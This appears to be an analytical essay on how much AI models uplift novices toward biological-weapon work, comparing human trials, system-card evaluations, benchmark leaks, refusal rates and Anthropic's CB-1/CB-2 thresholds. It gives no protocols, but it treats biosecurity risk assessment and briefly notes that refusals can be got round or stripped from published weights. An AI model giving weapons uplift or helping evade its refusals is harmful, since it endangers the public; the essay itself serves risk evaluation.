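The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first wrote accurate protocols for scientific experiments in late 2024, and that later work showed these protocols were feasible in a laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology task with a model as with the internet alone. The institute's internal studies also found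 that novices with AI access could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

That last finding doesn't conflict with Hong and colleagues' result. People who succeed with a model may not have needed it, and five people in their trial completed the core tasks without one. The fivefold figure comes from a comparison with the internet, but it measures whether people could write feasible instructions, not carry them out. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), also stresses that these are controlled tests, not real-world use.

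An Anthropic trial from 2026 shows the same pattern in written work. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent. These are the main comparisons side by side:

| Trial | What people had to produce | Internet or control | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three completed laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
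| Hong and colleagues | Successful cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers on a computer | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| AI Security Institute | A feasible written protocol | Baseline | Almost 5 times as likely |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A written virology protocol | 0.27 of the marks | 0.68 of the marks |

Time may explain part of the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of novices can write a sound plan in a day using the internet, and 80% can with a model. Over eight weeks of repeated attempts, the internet group may mostly catch up, reaching 70% compared with 85% for the model group. If only one in ten of them has the hands-on skill to carry out the plan, 7% of the internet group and 8.5% of the model group finish. The model group's success rate was four times as high after a day but is now only about 1.2 times as high, a difference that a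 trial with 77 people per group would almost certainly fail to detect.

Grading also matters, because a written protocol can earn partial credit despite several serious mistakes. *Section 2* reports that people who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a laboratory, one such failure could stop the work until someone finds it. Fewer failures should still mean faster troubleshooting, so Mythos Preview might well do better than the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, though the evidence for that so far comes from written work.

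### What the tests in system cards measure

In mid-2025, developers rarely reported trials with people in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. With groups that small, a few unusually able people could change the result.

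Other tests put questions directly to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the card for a model with extra training in biology, lists closed-ended questions on biological knowledge, multiple-choice virology problems and open-ended questions about what went wrong in an experiment. Its descriptions of these tests cover the skill tested and the form of the answer, but not whether the model could browse. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports question sets, an uplift trial and testing by experts. Neither a question set nor an uplift trial measures what search adds to the model itself. Measuring that would require asking the model the same questions with browsing off and then on, and checking for leaked answers.

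The Virology Capabilities Test is designed to test knowledge that matters in the laboratory and is hard to find through web searches, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Internet access helped Zhang and colleagues' novices little on this test. Experts with the internet got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. These results indirectly suggest that models have much of this knowledge in their weights or can infer it, and that blocking a few search results would not remove it.

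Leaked answers probably don't explain that result, since the answers to this test were not public. Two of Zhang and colleagues' other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, were public, and a few participants found the questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Novices with models beat the best model working alone most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. Leaked questions could also have contributed, and so could web access, because the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

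When developers correct a benchmark score for leaked answers, the change can be small. Anthropic found that 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp answers were contaminated by leaked sources, so it blocked those sources and reran the 11 problems. The model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This result doesn't show how much leaks affect scores on biology tests, which may be easier or harder to find online.

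Refusals can distort scores much more. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its sets. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what such a model can answer. The score on answered questions is a better guide to what someone could learn from the model by getting round the refusals, or by removing them if its weights are published, provided the model didn't refuse mainly the hard questions.

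### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It says the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it uses for its Fable models.

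Treating a model as having a capability is partly a precaution. Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). Such a decision doesn't mean that anyone has shown a novice making a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI made a comparable judgement when it placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 above its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry but below "Critical".

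Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams used the model for research on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the work in 16 hours unaided.

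These are estimates, and no control group tried the work without a model. Hong and colleagues' forecasters were also experts, and they expected far more success than occurred. The direction of the estimates is still plausible, because not all the participants here were novices and the work involved reading and calculation. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new and which technical details mattered. It sometimes cited papers that were only superficially relevant.

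That profile fits the difference between the two levels. Someone has already done the work for a known weapon, so a document or a stored fact could in principle supply each missing piece. No document contains the complete answer for a novel weapon. Search can supply premises, but the model or its user has to judge which matter and whether the combination would work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the CB-2 threshold. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the test used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons, and is now whether it could stand in for world-leading specialists. He calls this a weakening because it counts scarce expertise as the only bottleneck. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card, describes Mythos 5 without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift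 well-resourced threat actors" and still places it below CB-2. That placement would have been hard to defend under the old wording if the uplift applied to novel weapons.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would cross it. This seems right. Question scores clearly aren't decisive. Claude Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, as thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes, yet Anthropic considered it the weaker model because it checked its work unproductively and misjudged the scope of tasks.

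### Whether knowledge is the barrier

Some people argue that knowledge is a weak barrier because so much of it is public. They think a would-be attacker mainly lacks practical skill, materials and equipment, so a model that repeats or retrieves published facts changes little. Hong and colleagues' trial offers some support for this view. All the novices had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and models still didn't measurably raise the share who completed the core tasks.

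But 71 of the 76 people with the internet failed at those tasks, although guidance was available online. Even when information is public, a novice may be unable to identify the right page, understand it or notice what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for this expertise is the barrier, and that models are lowering it. Their novices beat internet-using experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The argument is strong for work on a computer, but they also extend it to tacit knowledge, which their tests could not measure because they involved no laboratory work.

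The two positions disagree more about which step stops most people than about the facts. A fivefold improvement in written protocols is alarming if that step is planning, but if it is hands-on work, the improvement mostly produces better plans that fail at the bench, at least until models get better at guiding people through it. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the limiting step varies by task. Models sped up cell culture, where written instructions were useful, but did little for cloning, where the models' advice was unreliable.

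A model that reads and combines papers quickly may help a trained biologist more than a novice, because the biologist already has the manual skills and can reject bad advice. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so their estimate doesn't apply to trained biologists. They also warn against treating it as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Repeating the trial with 2026 models, and with both trained biologists and novices, would address both gaps. It would also need far more participants or easier tasks, because another trial with nine successes would provide little evidence.
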